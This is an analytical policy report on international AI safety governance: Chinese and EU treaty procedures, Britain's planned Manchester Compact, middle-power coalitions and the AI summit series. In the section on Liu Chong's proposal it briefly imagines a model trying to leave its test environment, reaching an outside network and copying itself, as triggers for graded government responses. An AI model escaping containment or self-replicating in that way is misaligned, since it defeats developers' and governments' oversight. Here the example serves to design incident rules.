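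The founders include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with ten African and twelve Asian states, according to Arab 48's *بقيادة صينية* (2026). At least eight more governments signed on 30 and 31 July. EIN Presswire's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records that Brunei and Togo sent ministers to meet Liu, while Iran, Sudan, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica sent their ambassadors and Vietnam sent its chargé d'affaires. By November there were 38 founding members. None of the members named in these accounts belongs to the G7.

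China was the first state to ratify the agreement establishing the World AI Cooperation Organisation, on 6 November. Three days later, Guo was still talking about the process of setting the organisation up (曹 and 孙, 2026, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*). Russia's prime minister then signed a decree accepting the agreement and told the Russian foreign ministry to notify China, which acts as depositary (Казаков, 2026, *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ*).

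It is less certain whether the treaty is in force. Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026) gives 26 November as the date when both the treaty and the Russian decree take effect, but the date probably applies only to the decree. As of December 2026, it is safest to say that the organisation has been founded and China has ratified the treaty, but that it is not yet clear whether the organisation is operating.

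The agreement names safety among its aims, alongside benefit and fairness, but the planned work is mostly about development. Guo promised a focus on practical cooperation with the Global South, and Klerk.ru lists technology exchange, joint research and education, and the use of AI in industry and medicine. None of this requires members to limit or report anything. The organisation is a poor venue for an agreement that needs American participation, but it could still host training for officials in testing models or handling incidents. The Foreign Ministry would be the right office to approach with that idea.

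### How China approves a treaty

After signature, the Foreign Ministry or the responsible ministry sends the text to the State Council for review. The constitution gives the final decision on treaties and "important agreements" to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, a body of fewer than 200 members that usually meets every two months. If it agrees, the president ratifies the text. The 1990 law requires ratification for political treaties, texts that depart from existing Chinese law, and texts whose parties have made ratification a condition. Many other agreements need only State Council approval, and a political declaration needs neither ratification nor State Council approval.

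The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress voted to ratify the agreement establishing the World AI Cooperation Organization less than four months after the signing. The decision, printed in Beijing Daily's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026), has one operative sentence and no reservations. The committee's chairman, Zhao Leji, said the agreement was consistent with the basic principles of Chinese law and would help build political trust between its members, according to VietnamPlus' *Ủy ban Thường vụ Nhân đại toàn quốc Trung Quốc thông qua*. In the same speech, he told lawmakers to carry out the decisions of the Party's latest plenum.

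Because of that instruction, the vote is a much smaller obstacle than the two-thirds majority in the US Senate. Once the leadership wants a treaty, the Standing Committee will almost certainly approve it. The leadership can also leave a treaty unratified, as it has done with the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which China signed in 1996. Lobbying individual lawmakers would therefore achieve little. An incident agreement might still come before lawmakers if it required officials to disclose information that Chinese law protects as secret, and Chinese negotiators will want to settle that question before they sign.

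### Institutes as channels

Foreign groups seldom get to discuss an unfinished idea with a Chinese minister, but they can more easily meet scholars at institutes that belong to the state or work closely with it. These scholars write internal papers for officials and also publish in their own names. If a foreign government dislikes a proposal, the Chinese government can say it was only an academic's opinion.

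These contacts have sometimes preceded official talks. Brookings and a security centre at Tsinghua University have run an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security since 2019. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, credit it with helping to lay the groundwork for the 2024 Geneva meeting. They were arguing for more such diplomacy, and they do not show which officials took up which idea. Still, it is plausible that scholars test a subject for years before governments discuss it.

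An institute's parent body suggests who may read its papers. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR) is a large foreign-policy institute with links to the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service, so its scholars may have readers whom a university professor lacks. Visitors should assume that anything they say there can reach the ministry, and should not bring confidential information about AI models or security flaws.

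### Liu Chong's proposal

In late September 2026, just after Xi and Trump agreed on an AI dialogue and an incident channel, Liu Chong, who directs CICIR's centre for technology and strategy, published an article on what the two governments should discuss. 최 summarises Liu's argument in *AI 기술 패권 경쟁속 중국 '위험 공통언어 만들자 美에 제안*, based on a South China Morning Post report.

Liu assumes that competition will continue and may get worse. He wants a minimum system for managing AI risks that would survive this, so he asks neither country to change its industrial policy or share core technology or model parameters. The first task would be to create a common vocabulary that governments, companies and researchers all understand. They would have to agree, for example, which kinds of autonomous behaviour are dangerous, which actions by a model count as a security incident, and when rising risk should lead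 a developer to slow or stop training.

He is sceptical of fixed red lines, limits that no one may cross. He thinks AI changes too fast for anyone to draw a clear boundary between safe and dangerous systems, so governments should instead adjust their response as the risk changes, and understand each other better before they attempt comprehensive rules. In a simple version, governments might record a model's failed attempt to leave its test environment, notify each other if the model reached an outside network, and ask developers to suspend work if it began to copy itself.

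The example also shows a weakness in Liu's case. Governments still have to agree on the threshold that triggers each step up. They can revise a threshold without reopening the whole agreement, but a government under pressure can always argue that an incident belongs one level lower. A ban on a specific act is harder to reinterpret, and some Chinese scientists have endorsed such red lines in unofficial dialogues. An agreement can combine the two approaches, with a few firm prohibitions for the worst acts and graded responses for everything else.

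Parts of the article serve Chinese interests fairly directly. Liu argues that American companies should take the lead in disclosing risks because many of their most advanced models are closed. Chinese developers would find this easier, since they release many of their models openly. He also wants governments to oversee leading companies more strictly, so that a few firms do not set the rules in practice, and to turn mature safety tools into public goods that other countries can use.

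### Whether such articles reflect official thinking

CICIR's links to the security ministry make it unlikely that Liu contradicted the leadership's line, especially in the week after a summit, but they don't show that anyone instructed him to write. Chinese institutes compete for officials' attention, and a scholar may publish an idea hoping that the government will adopt it.

Official texts offer better evidence. Xi's 2023 initiative already called for testing based on risk levels and for graded management with a rapid response, and the cybersecurity reporting rules also use grades. Liu's preference for levels is close to existing policy, so it is weak evidence of what Beijing will accept beyond it.

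Events since September fit Liu's idea of keeping competition and safety apart. On 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected. Global Times reports that three days later Xi still asked Trump for closer coordination on AI safety risks. Wang Yi's speech in Xiong'an fits Liu's approach less well. Wang wanted a governance framework with broad support as early as possible, while Liu advises against rushing into comprehensive rules. Wang may have been thinking of the United Nations, and Liu only of the talks with Washington.

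The proposal to agree on when training should slow or stop has the least official support. No Chinese leader has publicly endorsed it, and it is hard to reconcile with Chan's account of policymakers who think the danger is distant. Chinese negotiators seem more likely to accept the shared vocabulary, since they would give up little by agreeing to it and the incident channel cannot work without it. An American official could test this by asking the Chinese side, in a formal session, to bring its own written definition of an AI incident to the next session.

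## The European Union, the United Kingdom and other states that can convene talks

Governments other than those of the United States and China can also convene talks, and two tried in late 2026. On 9 November, President Emmanuel Macron of France held a video call with about 50 leaders, researchers and company executives, and six governments signed the resulting Paris Call, a political declaration. On 30 November, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said he would seek an international text on AI safety during Britain's presidency of the G20, a forum of large economies. Neither leader needed another country's permission to begin, but making a treaty is harder, especially for the 27 members of the European Union (EU), which have transferred part of their treaty-making power to the EU.

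### The EU's treaty procedure

Article 218 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union sets out how the EU makes agreements with other countries and international organisations. The Council of the EU, where ministers from the member governments meet, takes most of the decisions. According to EUR-Lex's *Article 218* (2008), the Council authorizes the opening of talks, adopts negotiating directives, authorizes signature and concludes the agreement. The Council of the EU is separate from the Council of Europe, the 46-member organisation that produced the AI convention.

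The procedure starts with a recommendation from the European Commission, the EU's executive. If the agreement is mainly about foreign and security policy, the recommendation comes from the High Representative, who heads EU diplomacy. Anyone who wants the EU to open talks on AI safety should therefore begin at the Commission, where Henna Virkkunen has been responsible for technology since December 2024.

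The Council then decides whether to open talks and appoints a negotiator, usually the Commission. It can add directives on what to seek and what to refuse, which complete the negotiating mandate. It can also appoint a special committee to oversee the talks, as the Institute for Government's *UK–EU future relationship* explains. Officials from the member states sit on this committee and the negotiator must consult them, so they can influence the text before it is final. The government holding the rotating presidency chairs most Council meetings. Ireland holds the presidency until 31 December 2026, followed by Lithuania for six months.

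The negotiator must keep the European Parliament informed at every stage of the talks. Once the text is ready, the Council authorizes signature and can allow the agreement to apply provisionally.

The next step is Parliament's consent, which Article 218(6), as reproduced by Lewik, requires in five cases, including agreements in fields where Parliament and the Council normally legislate together. The Institute for Government describes consent as a requirement for every EU agreement, which is broader than the article's wording. Parliament and the Council passed the EU's AI Act of 2024 together, so an AI safety treaty would almost certainly need consent. Parliament can only accept or reject the text. In March 2026 it approved the Council of Europe's AI convention by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to dnoticias.pt's *Parlamento Europeu aprova assinatura de acordo sobre inteligência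 artificial*. Its civil liberties committee had already backed the convention after work led by the Portuguese member Paulo Cunha, as Diário de Notícias' *Comissão LIBE aprova relatório com cunho português* reports. Cunha and his committee colleagues would be sensible people to brief on the next AI treaty.

Finally, the Council adopts the decision that binds the Union. According to the Council of the EU's *International agreements and the role of the Council*, it mostly decides by qualified majority, normally 55% of the member states representing 65% of the EU's population. Some subjects, including most of foreign and security policy, need unanimity. The Council could therefore approve an agreement about the duties of AI developers despite objections from a few governments, but a single government could block an agreement about security policy.

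The Court of Justice can also block an agreement. A member state, Parliament, the Council or the Commission may ask it beforehand whether the text is compatible with the EU's founding treaties. Under the treaties' title on *International Agreements*, an agreement the court finds incompatible cannot enter into force unless negotiators amend it or the member states revise the treaties. In 2014, such an opinion stopped the EU from joining the European Convention on Human Rights.

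Article 218 does not cover political declarations, but the Commission still needs the Council's approval before endorsing one on the EU's behalf. In 2016 the court annulled the Commission's decision to sign a non-binding memorandum with Switzerland because the Council had not approved it first. A summit host who wants the EU to endorse a declaration should allow time for that approval.

### When the Union has to negotiate

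Whether the Union or its member states negotiate depends on the subject. In areas of exclusive competence, only the Union can act, and member states don't ratify the agreement, as EUR-Lex explains. Trade is always one of these areas. The Union also has exclusive competence over any agreement that could affect common EU rules or change their scope.

That second ground probably covers a large part of AI safety. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and to report serious incidents. A treaty with its own definition of a serious incident, or a different deadline for reporting one, would affect those rules. France and the Netherlands could not then conclude that treaty on their own.

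The EU's AI Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, and national security remains the responsibility of each member state. So national governments would negotiate limits on autonomous weapons themselves, though they might coordinate in Brussels.

A broad treaty could cover both what AI developers must do and military questions. The EU usually handles such a treaty as a mixed agreement, which the Union and all 27 members sign and ratify. Ratification can take many years. The EU's trade agreement with Canada has applied provisionally since 2017, but several national parliaments had still not approved it in 2025. Negotiators who want the EU to join quickly should limit the treaty to developers' obligations and put military questions in a separate agreement.

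Which government actors must be involved in an agreement depends partly on whether it is binding, as the Paris Call shows. Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* lists the six signatory states as Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands, and reports that no EU representative was on the list of participants. The three EU members among them could sign without the Union because the declaration is not binding. If Macron wanted to turn its promises on model evaluation and incident reporting into a treaty, he would probably have to ask the Commission to negotiate it.

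### The AI Office and the External Action Service

The Commission's AI Office supervises developers of general-purpose models under the AI Act. It can demand documents from them and run its own evaluations of their models. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Few AI safety institutes have comparable legal powers. In treaty talks the office would supply definitions and technical annexes, and it would probably receive incident reports afterwards. It cannot open negotiations or sign an agreement in its own right.

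The European External Action Service is the EU's diplomatic service. It works under the High Representative, a post Kaja Kallas has held since December 2024, and runs the EU's delegations abroad. Its diplomats can find out what other governments would accept, and they deal with military AI. The Commission represents the EU on most other subjects. A proposal on incident reporting belongs with the AI Office, and one on autonomous weapons belongs with the External Action Service and the national defence ministries.

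### The United Kingdom

Britain has negotiated for itself since it left the EU in 2020. Ministers make treaties under powers inherited from the Crown and don't need Parliament's permission to open talks. In practice, the prime minister makes the decisions on a subject this prominent.

Burnham set out his plan before the Liaison Committee, a group of House of Commons committee chairs. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) calls the intended text the "Manchester Compact" and lists four aims. People should be able to tell when an AI system is going wrong and intervene. Developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should serve the public and be kept from people who would misuse it. Leaders would agree the compact at the G20 summit in Manchester on 27 and 28 November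 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards*.

The British prime minister also announced a cabinet committee on AI, with himself as chair. Cabinet committees settle disputes between departments, and their decisions bind all ministers, so this one will probably approve Britain's negotiating position. The committee makes the prime minister's staff more important to outsiders than they were when the technology department handled most AI questions.

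The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology has been the lead ministry on AI. Liz Kendall, who headed it in April 2026, before Burnham took office, said that month that Britain would work on AI security with "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada (ARY News, *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*, 2026). Middle powers are states with real economic or diplomatic weight that are not superpowers. Burnham has since put a separate AI minister in his cabinet, though he admits he took some persuading. Kanishka Narayan was minister for AI in October 2026 and is the obvious person to write to below the prime minister.

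The Foreign Office has more say over the legal form of an AI agreement than over what Britain wants from the talks. Its lawyers advise on whether a text is binding, and its treaty staff prepare full powers for British signatories and lay treaties before Parliament.

The AI Security Institute provides the technical evidence. In February 2025 the government renamed it from the AI Safety Institute and directed it to focus on AI risks involving chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. Burnham has asked it to publish proposals for international standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December 2026, and offered its expertise to other countries. The October budget gave it another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges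 more funding to guard against AI risks*.

The institute has no legal right to test a company's model and depends on agreements with developers. The US government can interfere with those agreements. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* cites a Politico report that in September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until the US government had tested them. That month the institute acknowledged that no organisation outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. On 12 October Narayan said that Britain had secured access to the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, after weeks of work with the US government and the companies.

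A law could give the institute firmer rights, at least over companies that operate in Britain. But the government wants an international agreement before it introduces dedicated AI legislation, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). The drawback is that Burnham will be asking other governments to make developers report incidents while Britain has no AI law of its own that does so.

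### Parliament's 21 sitting days

The Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 gives Parliament a chance to object before the government ratifies a treaty. A minister lays the signed text before both Houses with an explanatory memorandum. If neither House votes against ratification within 21 sitting days, the government can ratify. Only days on which both Houses sit count, so the period usually lasts more than a month, and much longer if it includes a recess.

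If the House of Lords objects to a treaty, the minister can still ratify it after explaining why. If the House of Commons objects, the minister must give reasons and wait another 21 sitting days. The Commons can object again each time, so in theory it can block a treaty indefinitely. But no rule guarantees MPs a debate or a vote, and the government controls most of the timetable, so MPs who want to stop a treaty first have to find time to vote on it.

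Ministers can skip the procedure in exceptional cases, though not once either House has voted against the treaty. The Act doesn't apply to treaties that bind Britain on signature, or to political declarations. The Manchester Compact, if it is a declaration, would therefore need no approval from Parliament. But a treaty does not change British law by itself. If it required companies to do something new, Parliament would normally have to legislate, which would give MPs much more influence than the 21-day procedure does.

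### Six other governments

The arrangements in six other capitals are below. Dates show when a person held or took up a post, or when an institution or rule began or was in use. A dash means the position is unclear.

| Country | Who decides | Lead ministry | AI envoy | Technical body | Treaty approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | President Emmanuel Macron (November 2026) | — | Anne Bouverot, for the Paris summit (February 2025) | INESIA, the national institute for AI evaluation and security (January 2025) | President ratifies; Parliament must first pass a law if the treaty changes legislation or commits public money, among other cases (1958 constitution) |
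| India | Prime Minister Narendra Modi, with the cabinet (February 2026) | Electronics and Information Technology (February 2026) | — | IndiaAI Safety Institute (announced January 2025) | Cabinet approves; Parliament acts only if new law is needed (1950 constitution) |
| Japan | Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi (November 2026) | Cabinet Office coordinates AI policy (2025) | — | Japan AI Safety Institute (February 2024) | Cabinet concludes; the Diet, Japan's parliament, approves important treaties (1947 constitution) |
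| South Korea | President Lee Jae-myung (took office June 2025) | Science and ICT (2025) | — | Korean AI Safety Institute (November 2024) | President ratifies; National Assembly consents to listed kinds, including treaties that need legislation (1987 constitution) |
| Canada | Prime Minister Mark Carney (November 2026) | Innovation, Science and Economic Development (2025) | — | Canadian AI Safety Institute (November 2024) | Cabinet approves; the House of Commons normally has 21 sitting days to examine the text (2008 policy) |
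| Singapore | Prime Minister Lawrence Wong (took office May 2024) | Digital Development and Information (2024) | — | Singapore AI Safety Institute (2024) | Cabinet approves; Parliament acts only if new law is needed (practice in 2025) |

Foreign ministries negotiate treaties in most of these countries, so the ministry in the third column seldom does. Responsibility for declarations varies. Canada published the Paris text as a statement from its prime minister, *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), while the Dutch foreign ministry is responsible for its government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). Checking who issued a declaration is often the quickest way to find out which office is handling the issue.

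Approval rules also affect which governments can join first. Canada, India, Singapore and Britain can join a treaty without a vote in parliament if existing law is sufficient. Organisers who want an agreement to enter into force early could require only a few ratifications and ask these governments to ratify first.

### Whether to begin without Washington and Beijing

Proposals for an agreement led by middle powers became common in 2026, partly because the United States and China had agreed on so little. *With China and the US locked in an AI race*, a February opinion article in Mint, argues that each country uses the other's speed as an excuse for not slowing down. If so, other governments may have to wait indefinitely for the two to act.

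Supporters rely most on market access. Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr want India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's members to admit AI products only if developers accept testing before release and independent audits. *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (PYMNTS, 2026), a summary of their article, says they want these countries to agree on red lines before the Geneva summit in June 2027. There is some evidence that this method works. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which explains how to comply with the AI Act. They had no such law at home and presumably signed because they want European customers. But Meta refused to sign and kept its European business.

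Market access has two weaknesses. First, it gives governments little influence over a model the company never sells. A rule about products on sale in Tokyo or Berlin would probably not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during testing. A developer that uses a powerful model only for its own research could also largely avoid such rules.

The other weakness is dependence on American models. The threat to close a market works only if the company would lose more than the country. British ministers spent weeks in the autumn trying to keep access to these models, and Narayan told the same audience that advanced AI had helped find and fix more than a thousand vulnerabilities in two government pilots. A government that relies on the models for cyber defence will hesitate to shut them out. A large coalition would be in a better position than Britain alone, provided its members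 stayed united when Washington offered some of them early access.

Some of these states could apply more direct pressure through supply chains. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and South Korean companies produce most of the specialised memory that AI chips need. Governments could in principle restrict these supplies to affect training itself. But the Netherlands and Japan restricted exports of chipmaking equipment to China in 2023 after pressure from the United States. Restricting supplies to American companies would be a far bigger step. ASML's machines also contain American components, which gives the US government legal leverage. Japan and South Korea have joined Pax Silica, a US-led partnership on AI supply chains.

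The think tanks that stress these industrial strengths mostly want to use them for purposes other than a safety agreement. *Capability club*, from the European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), proposes that middle powers pool money and research to build their own advanced models. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that middle powers can together preserve "meaningful technological agency", although none of them alone can match the United States or China. Both aims are reasonable, but neither would slow a dangerous project in California or Shenzhen, and a successful club would add another group of developers to the race.

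Supporters also say that an early text can set terms for states that join later. Macron's declaration is a modest example. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) commits the participants to a common framework for evaluating advanced models and managing their risks, which builds on existing frameworks, and it remains open to new signatories. Bessent joined the call, so the American government at least heard the discussion. British, Japanese and Sierra Leonean leaders also took part, but Al Bayan's list of signatories doesn't include their countries. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that Takaichi supported more exchanges on risk assessment but stressed that states could supervise models in different ways. The UK government's *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026) mentions the AI Security Institute and the G20 but not a signature.

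The Paris Call also shows that developers can sign a text without their home government. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French company Mistral signed it and promised mechanisms for shutting down their models (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). The French safety group CeSIA told Stanciuc that the Call lacks enforcement power, and Libnanews found no timetable or penalties in the French announcement. The companies have done little more than make a public promise that journalists and customers can hold them to.

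Critics point out that most leading AI developers are outside the middle powers. According to ECFR, the United States and China host around 90% of the world's supercomputing capacity and released 73 cutting-edge models in 2024, against 13 from everywhere else. Kendall (2026), in *Rebuilding Britain for the new world*, said that five American companies control 70% of the computing power used for AI. A cap on training that only middle powers accepted would therefore restrain almost nobody. In BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails*, a Canadian policy adviser said that "nothing would happen" if Carney called for a pause in AI development. No coalition of middle powers can halt the release of an Anthropic model, as the same article notes the US government had just done.

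American absence may also discourage other governments. At a summit on military AI in Spain in February 2026, the United States and China declined to sign a declaration, and only 35 of the 85 countries present signed, according to Asia Financial's *China, US Opt Out of Global Pledge on AI Use*. Around 60 had endorsed earlier texts that the United States supported. Some delegates said uncertainty about relations with Washington had made their governments hesitate. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, said some governments were also uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. It is hard to tell how much each reason mattered. Organisers who proceed without the United States will probably also lose some of its partners, particularly if the text contains specific commitments.

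A March report by the London think tank Chatham House (2026) is more pessimistic still, arguing that the economics and politics of AI make global coordination close to impossible at present and that governments should prepare to act after a crisis. Even if it is right, drafting an agreement now would be useful. After a serious accident, leaders will look for a text they can adopt within days, and they are more likely to find a good one if a few governments have already written it and tried it out.

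The critics are right about limits on training, but some other agreements would be useful even if neither superpower joined. Canada, Japan and the EU could require companies that sell there to report serious incidents, and could warn each other when a report arrives. Their institutes could agree on common tests and publish the results. These measures depend mainly on laws that the participants can pass themselves. Britain has a further advantage because Google DeepMind is based in London, though its American parent company could move sensitive work elsewhere.

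The G20 is a difficult place for Burnham to pursue the Manchester Compact because it works by consensus, so the United States, China or Russia could each block it. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) concludes that Britain can lead but needs the support of both Washington and Beijing. Officials seem to be considering a way around this. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, which summarises a Politico analysis, quotes a senior figure familiar with the discussions who wants something like a "coalition of the willing". Politico expects Burnham to avoid any big move in Miami and to begin with private talks.

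A coalition could sign its own declaration in Manchester, outside the G20's formal conclusions. Burnham would not have to weaken the text until every member accepted it, but he would lose the main benefit of using the G20, which is that the United States and China are members. He could delay that choice by starting with the AI Security Institute's proposed standards. If American and Chinese officials are willing to discuss them at a technical level, he has a reason to keep seeking a text that all G20 members can accept. If they refuse, he would still have most of a year to recruit the governments that signed in Paris and those that only listened.

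## Summits hosted by one government, from Bletchley Park to Geneva

A summit is the simplest way to start talks on AI. A leader names a date, officials negotiate a political declaration, and the governments that accept the wording endorse it. Britain held the first summit in the series at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and South Korea, France and India followed. Switzerland will host the fifth in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. The series has no founding treaty and no permanent secretariat, so each host chooses its own theme. Since Bletchley, hosts have increasingly put economic opportunity ahead of safety.

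### What Sunak decided and what his officials did

Rishi Sunak, then British prime minister, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on 24 May 2023. Two weeks later, at the start of a visit to Washington, he announced that Britain would host a global summit on AI safety that autumn. According to UVEK (2026), the Swiss department now preparing the Geneva summit, he wanted to draw attention to AI's rapid development and its security risks. Gill, in *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off*, suspected that he was also thinking about his legacy.

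Britain called the Bletchley Park summit without a request from any international body, and it needed no other government's agreement. Sunak decided to hold the meeting, focus it on safety, and invite China. He left most of the remaining work to two representatives, whom the government named on 24 August along with the venue. Matt Clifford, a technology investor who chaired the government research agency ARIA, knew the companies. Jonathan Black was a career official who knew how governments negotiate a text. He had been deputy national security adviser and Britain's "sherpa", the person who prepares G7 and G20 summits for the prime minister.

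On 4 September the British government published five objectives for the Bletchley Park summit. It wanted countries to reach a shared understanding of the risks from frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) and to agree on a process for working together. It also wanted to discuss what developers should do to make their models safer, find areas for joint research, including testing, and show how safe development would let AI do good. None of the objectives involved binding rules, which is one reason eight weeks of preparation were enough.

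Clifford and Black sounded out other governments and took advice from companies, researchers and think tanks, while the technology department organised the event. Officials in London and other capitals did most of the work on the declaration in September and October. They settled the text before the delegates arrived, so it was too late for ministers to change it at Bletchley. The British government published the declaration on the first day of the summit.

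### The invitation to China

Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre who attended the Bletchley Park summit, described Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's invitation to China as "a very big call". In the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, he presumed that Sunak had obtained American consent first. Martin thought Sunak was right to invite China, arguing that rules could not be called global without China's signature and that leaving the country out would not have slowed its AI development.

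Some members of Sunak's party opposed inviting China. Liz Truss, his predecessor, wrote to ask him to withdraw the invitation, arguing that Beijing saw AI as a means of state control. Sunak replied in a speech on 26 October that any serious strategy had to at least try to engage all the leading AI powers.

By then, British officials had spent weeks persuading the Chinese government to take part. The foreign secretary, James Cleverly, had visited Beijing on 30 August and publicly defended the invitation in September. Still, Gill writes that organisers did not have confirmation from key delegates until very late. Sunak could invite China without anyone else's agreement, but his diplomats had to persuade Beijing to accept and could not make it decide faster.

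China's representative, Wu Zhaohui, attended on the first day, 1 November, when 28 countries and the EU endorsed the Bletchley Declaration. The signatories, including the United States and China, accepted that frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". On the second day, Sunak and a smaller group of governments and companies met without China and agreed that governments would test new models. This arrangement made China's invitation easier to defend in Britain and in Washington, but it excluded China from the most practical part of the summit.

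### Seoul, Paris and New Delhi

Sunak secured the next two hosts before the Bletchley summit ended, and the series has continued because another government volunteered to host each time. The host decides which office runs the summit.

| Summit | Responsible office | Main text | Who endorsed it | Who stayed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 1–2 November 2023 | Prime Minister's Office, with the technology department | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU | No country that attended |
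| Seoul, 21–22 May 2024 | President's office for the leaders' session; Ministry of Science and ICT for the ministers' session | Seoul Declaration; Seoul Ministerial Statement | 10 countries and the EU; 27 countries and the EU | China did not join the ministers' statement |
| Paris, 10–11 February 2025 | President's office, with Anne Bouverot as envoy | Statement on inclusive and sustainable AI | About 60 countries, including China and India | The United States and Britain |
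| New Delhi, February 2026 | Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology | New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact | More than 80 countries, including the United States, China and Britain | No leading AI power |

Britain co-hosted the Seoul summit, which helped keep safety on the agenda, although South Korea added innovation and inclusion as equal themes. President Yoon Suk Yeol and Sunak chaired the leaders' session by video, and their science and technology ministers chaired a meeting in Seoul the next day. UVEK describes the summit as smaller than Bletchley, with lower-ranking attendees. Yet it produced more for safety than either of the two larger summits that followed. Sixteen companies promised to publish how they would measure severe risks, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep those risks below a limit they had set. One of them was Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer,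 even though the Chinese government did not join the ministers' statement.

Macron called his meeting the AI Action Summit. Safety came under "trust", one of five themes. The Swiss department UVEK writes that, unlike Bletchley and Seoul, the summit concentrated on using AI in the public interest and on presenting France as a centre of technology. At the summit, Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in AI in France. UVEK also credits Paris with bringing the summits a new level of global attention, so the change of theme probably worked well for the host.

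The United States and Britain refused to sign in Paris. Vice President Vance told delegates he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety, and warned them against excessive regulation. The British government complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security. The United States objected to regulation in general and to being governed from abroad. Macron had played down safety and still did not get the American signature, so a host cannot count on winning American support by dropping the subject.

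India renamed the meeting again, as the AI Impact Summit, and organised it around people, the planet and progress. One of its seven working groups covered safe and trusted AI. Prime Minister Modi's officials won the widest support of any summit so far for a declaration that relied on voluntary cooperation. Much of the declaration was about making AI available to more countries. Leading developers separately promised to share data on how people use their models and to test them in more languages. Both promises are useful to India, but they have little to do with the catastrophic harm governments mentioned at Bletchley.

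The theme changed because most governments don't have a leading AI developer, and they worry about missing the benefits at least as much as about an accident in someone else's laboratory. A host that wants dozens of ministers to attend will offer their countries some benefit. Safety can return to the agenda when events make it urgent, as when Macron convened leaders for the Paris Call in November 2026 after a summer of AI incidents. Safety advocates can also present their proposals in terms of the host's theme. For instance, an independent test of a model reassures a government that wants to buy the model as well as one that fears it.

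### What outlasted the summits

Gill's list of results includes several that went beyond the Bletchley declaration, and some of them still exist. Critics nevertheless say these meetings produce only declarations. Martin accepted part of this criticism within days of Bletchley, writing that both the declaration and the testing agreement were thin on detail. He thought the word "summit" had been a mistake because it made people expect leaders to argue over a binding text until four in the morning.

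The International AI Safety Report began at the Bletchley summit, where governments agreed to support a "State of the Science" report chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, with a secretariat in Britain. An advisory panel modelled on the UN's climate panel was to support the work. Bengio's team published an interim version in May 2024, just before the Seoul summit, and full reports in January 2025 and February 2026, just before the Paris and New Delhi summits. About 100 experts contributed to each full report, and around 30 governments nominated members of the advisory panel. The report makes no policy recommendations, which makes it easier for governments that disagree about policy to support it.

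Chinese experts have contributed to the International AI Safety Report from the start, but the United States declined to back the 2026 edition. It is now harder to hold American negotiators to the report's findings, but other delegates can still cite evidence reviewed by experts from dozens of countries, including experts named by their own governments. This helps modestly, because officials often disagree about whether a danger exists at all.

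The network of AI safety institutes also came out of the summit series. The British and American governments announced their institutes in the week of the Bletchley summit. In Seoul, ten countries and the EU declared their intent to connect such institutes, and the United States hosted the network's first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024. The founding members were nine countries and the EU, but not China. Some founding members have since tested the same models together to see whether their methods give comparable results in different languages.

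The members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025, dropping the word "safety" much as Britain and the United States had done with their own institutes. The network's survival is fairly strong evidence that technical cooperation can outlast the leaders who start it, because Sunak and Yoon had both left office by then and the new American administration had little sympathy for the project's original aims.

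The promise on testing has been less successful. Gill described it as a multilateral agreement under which developers would submit models for governments to test. It was not legally binding, so when the White House reportedly intervened to delay the British institute's access to new models in September 2026, Britain could only negotiate.

The companies' promises in Seoul had mixed results. Several developers published their first safety policies because the Paris summit was their deadline. A 2025 California law then required the largest developers to publish such policies, and the EU's code of practice asks for something similar. Legislators had other reasons to act and might have done so without the promises, but a practice is easier to make compulsory once most of the companies concerned have said they will follow it.

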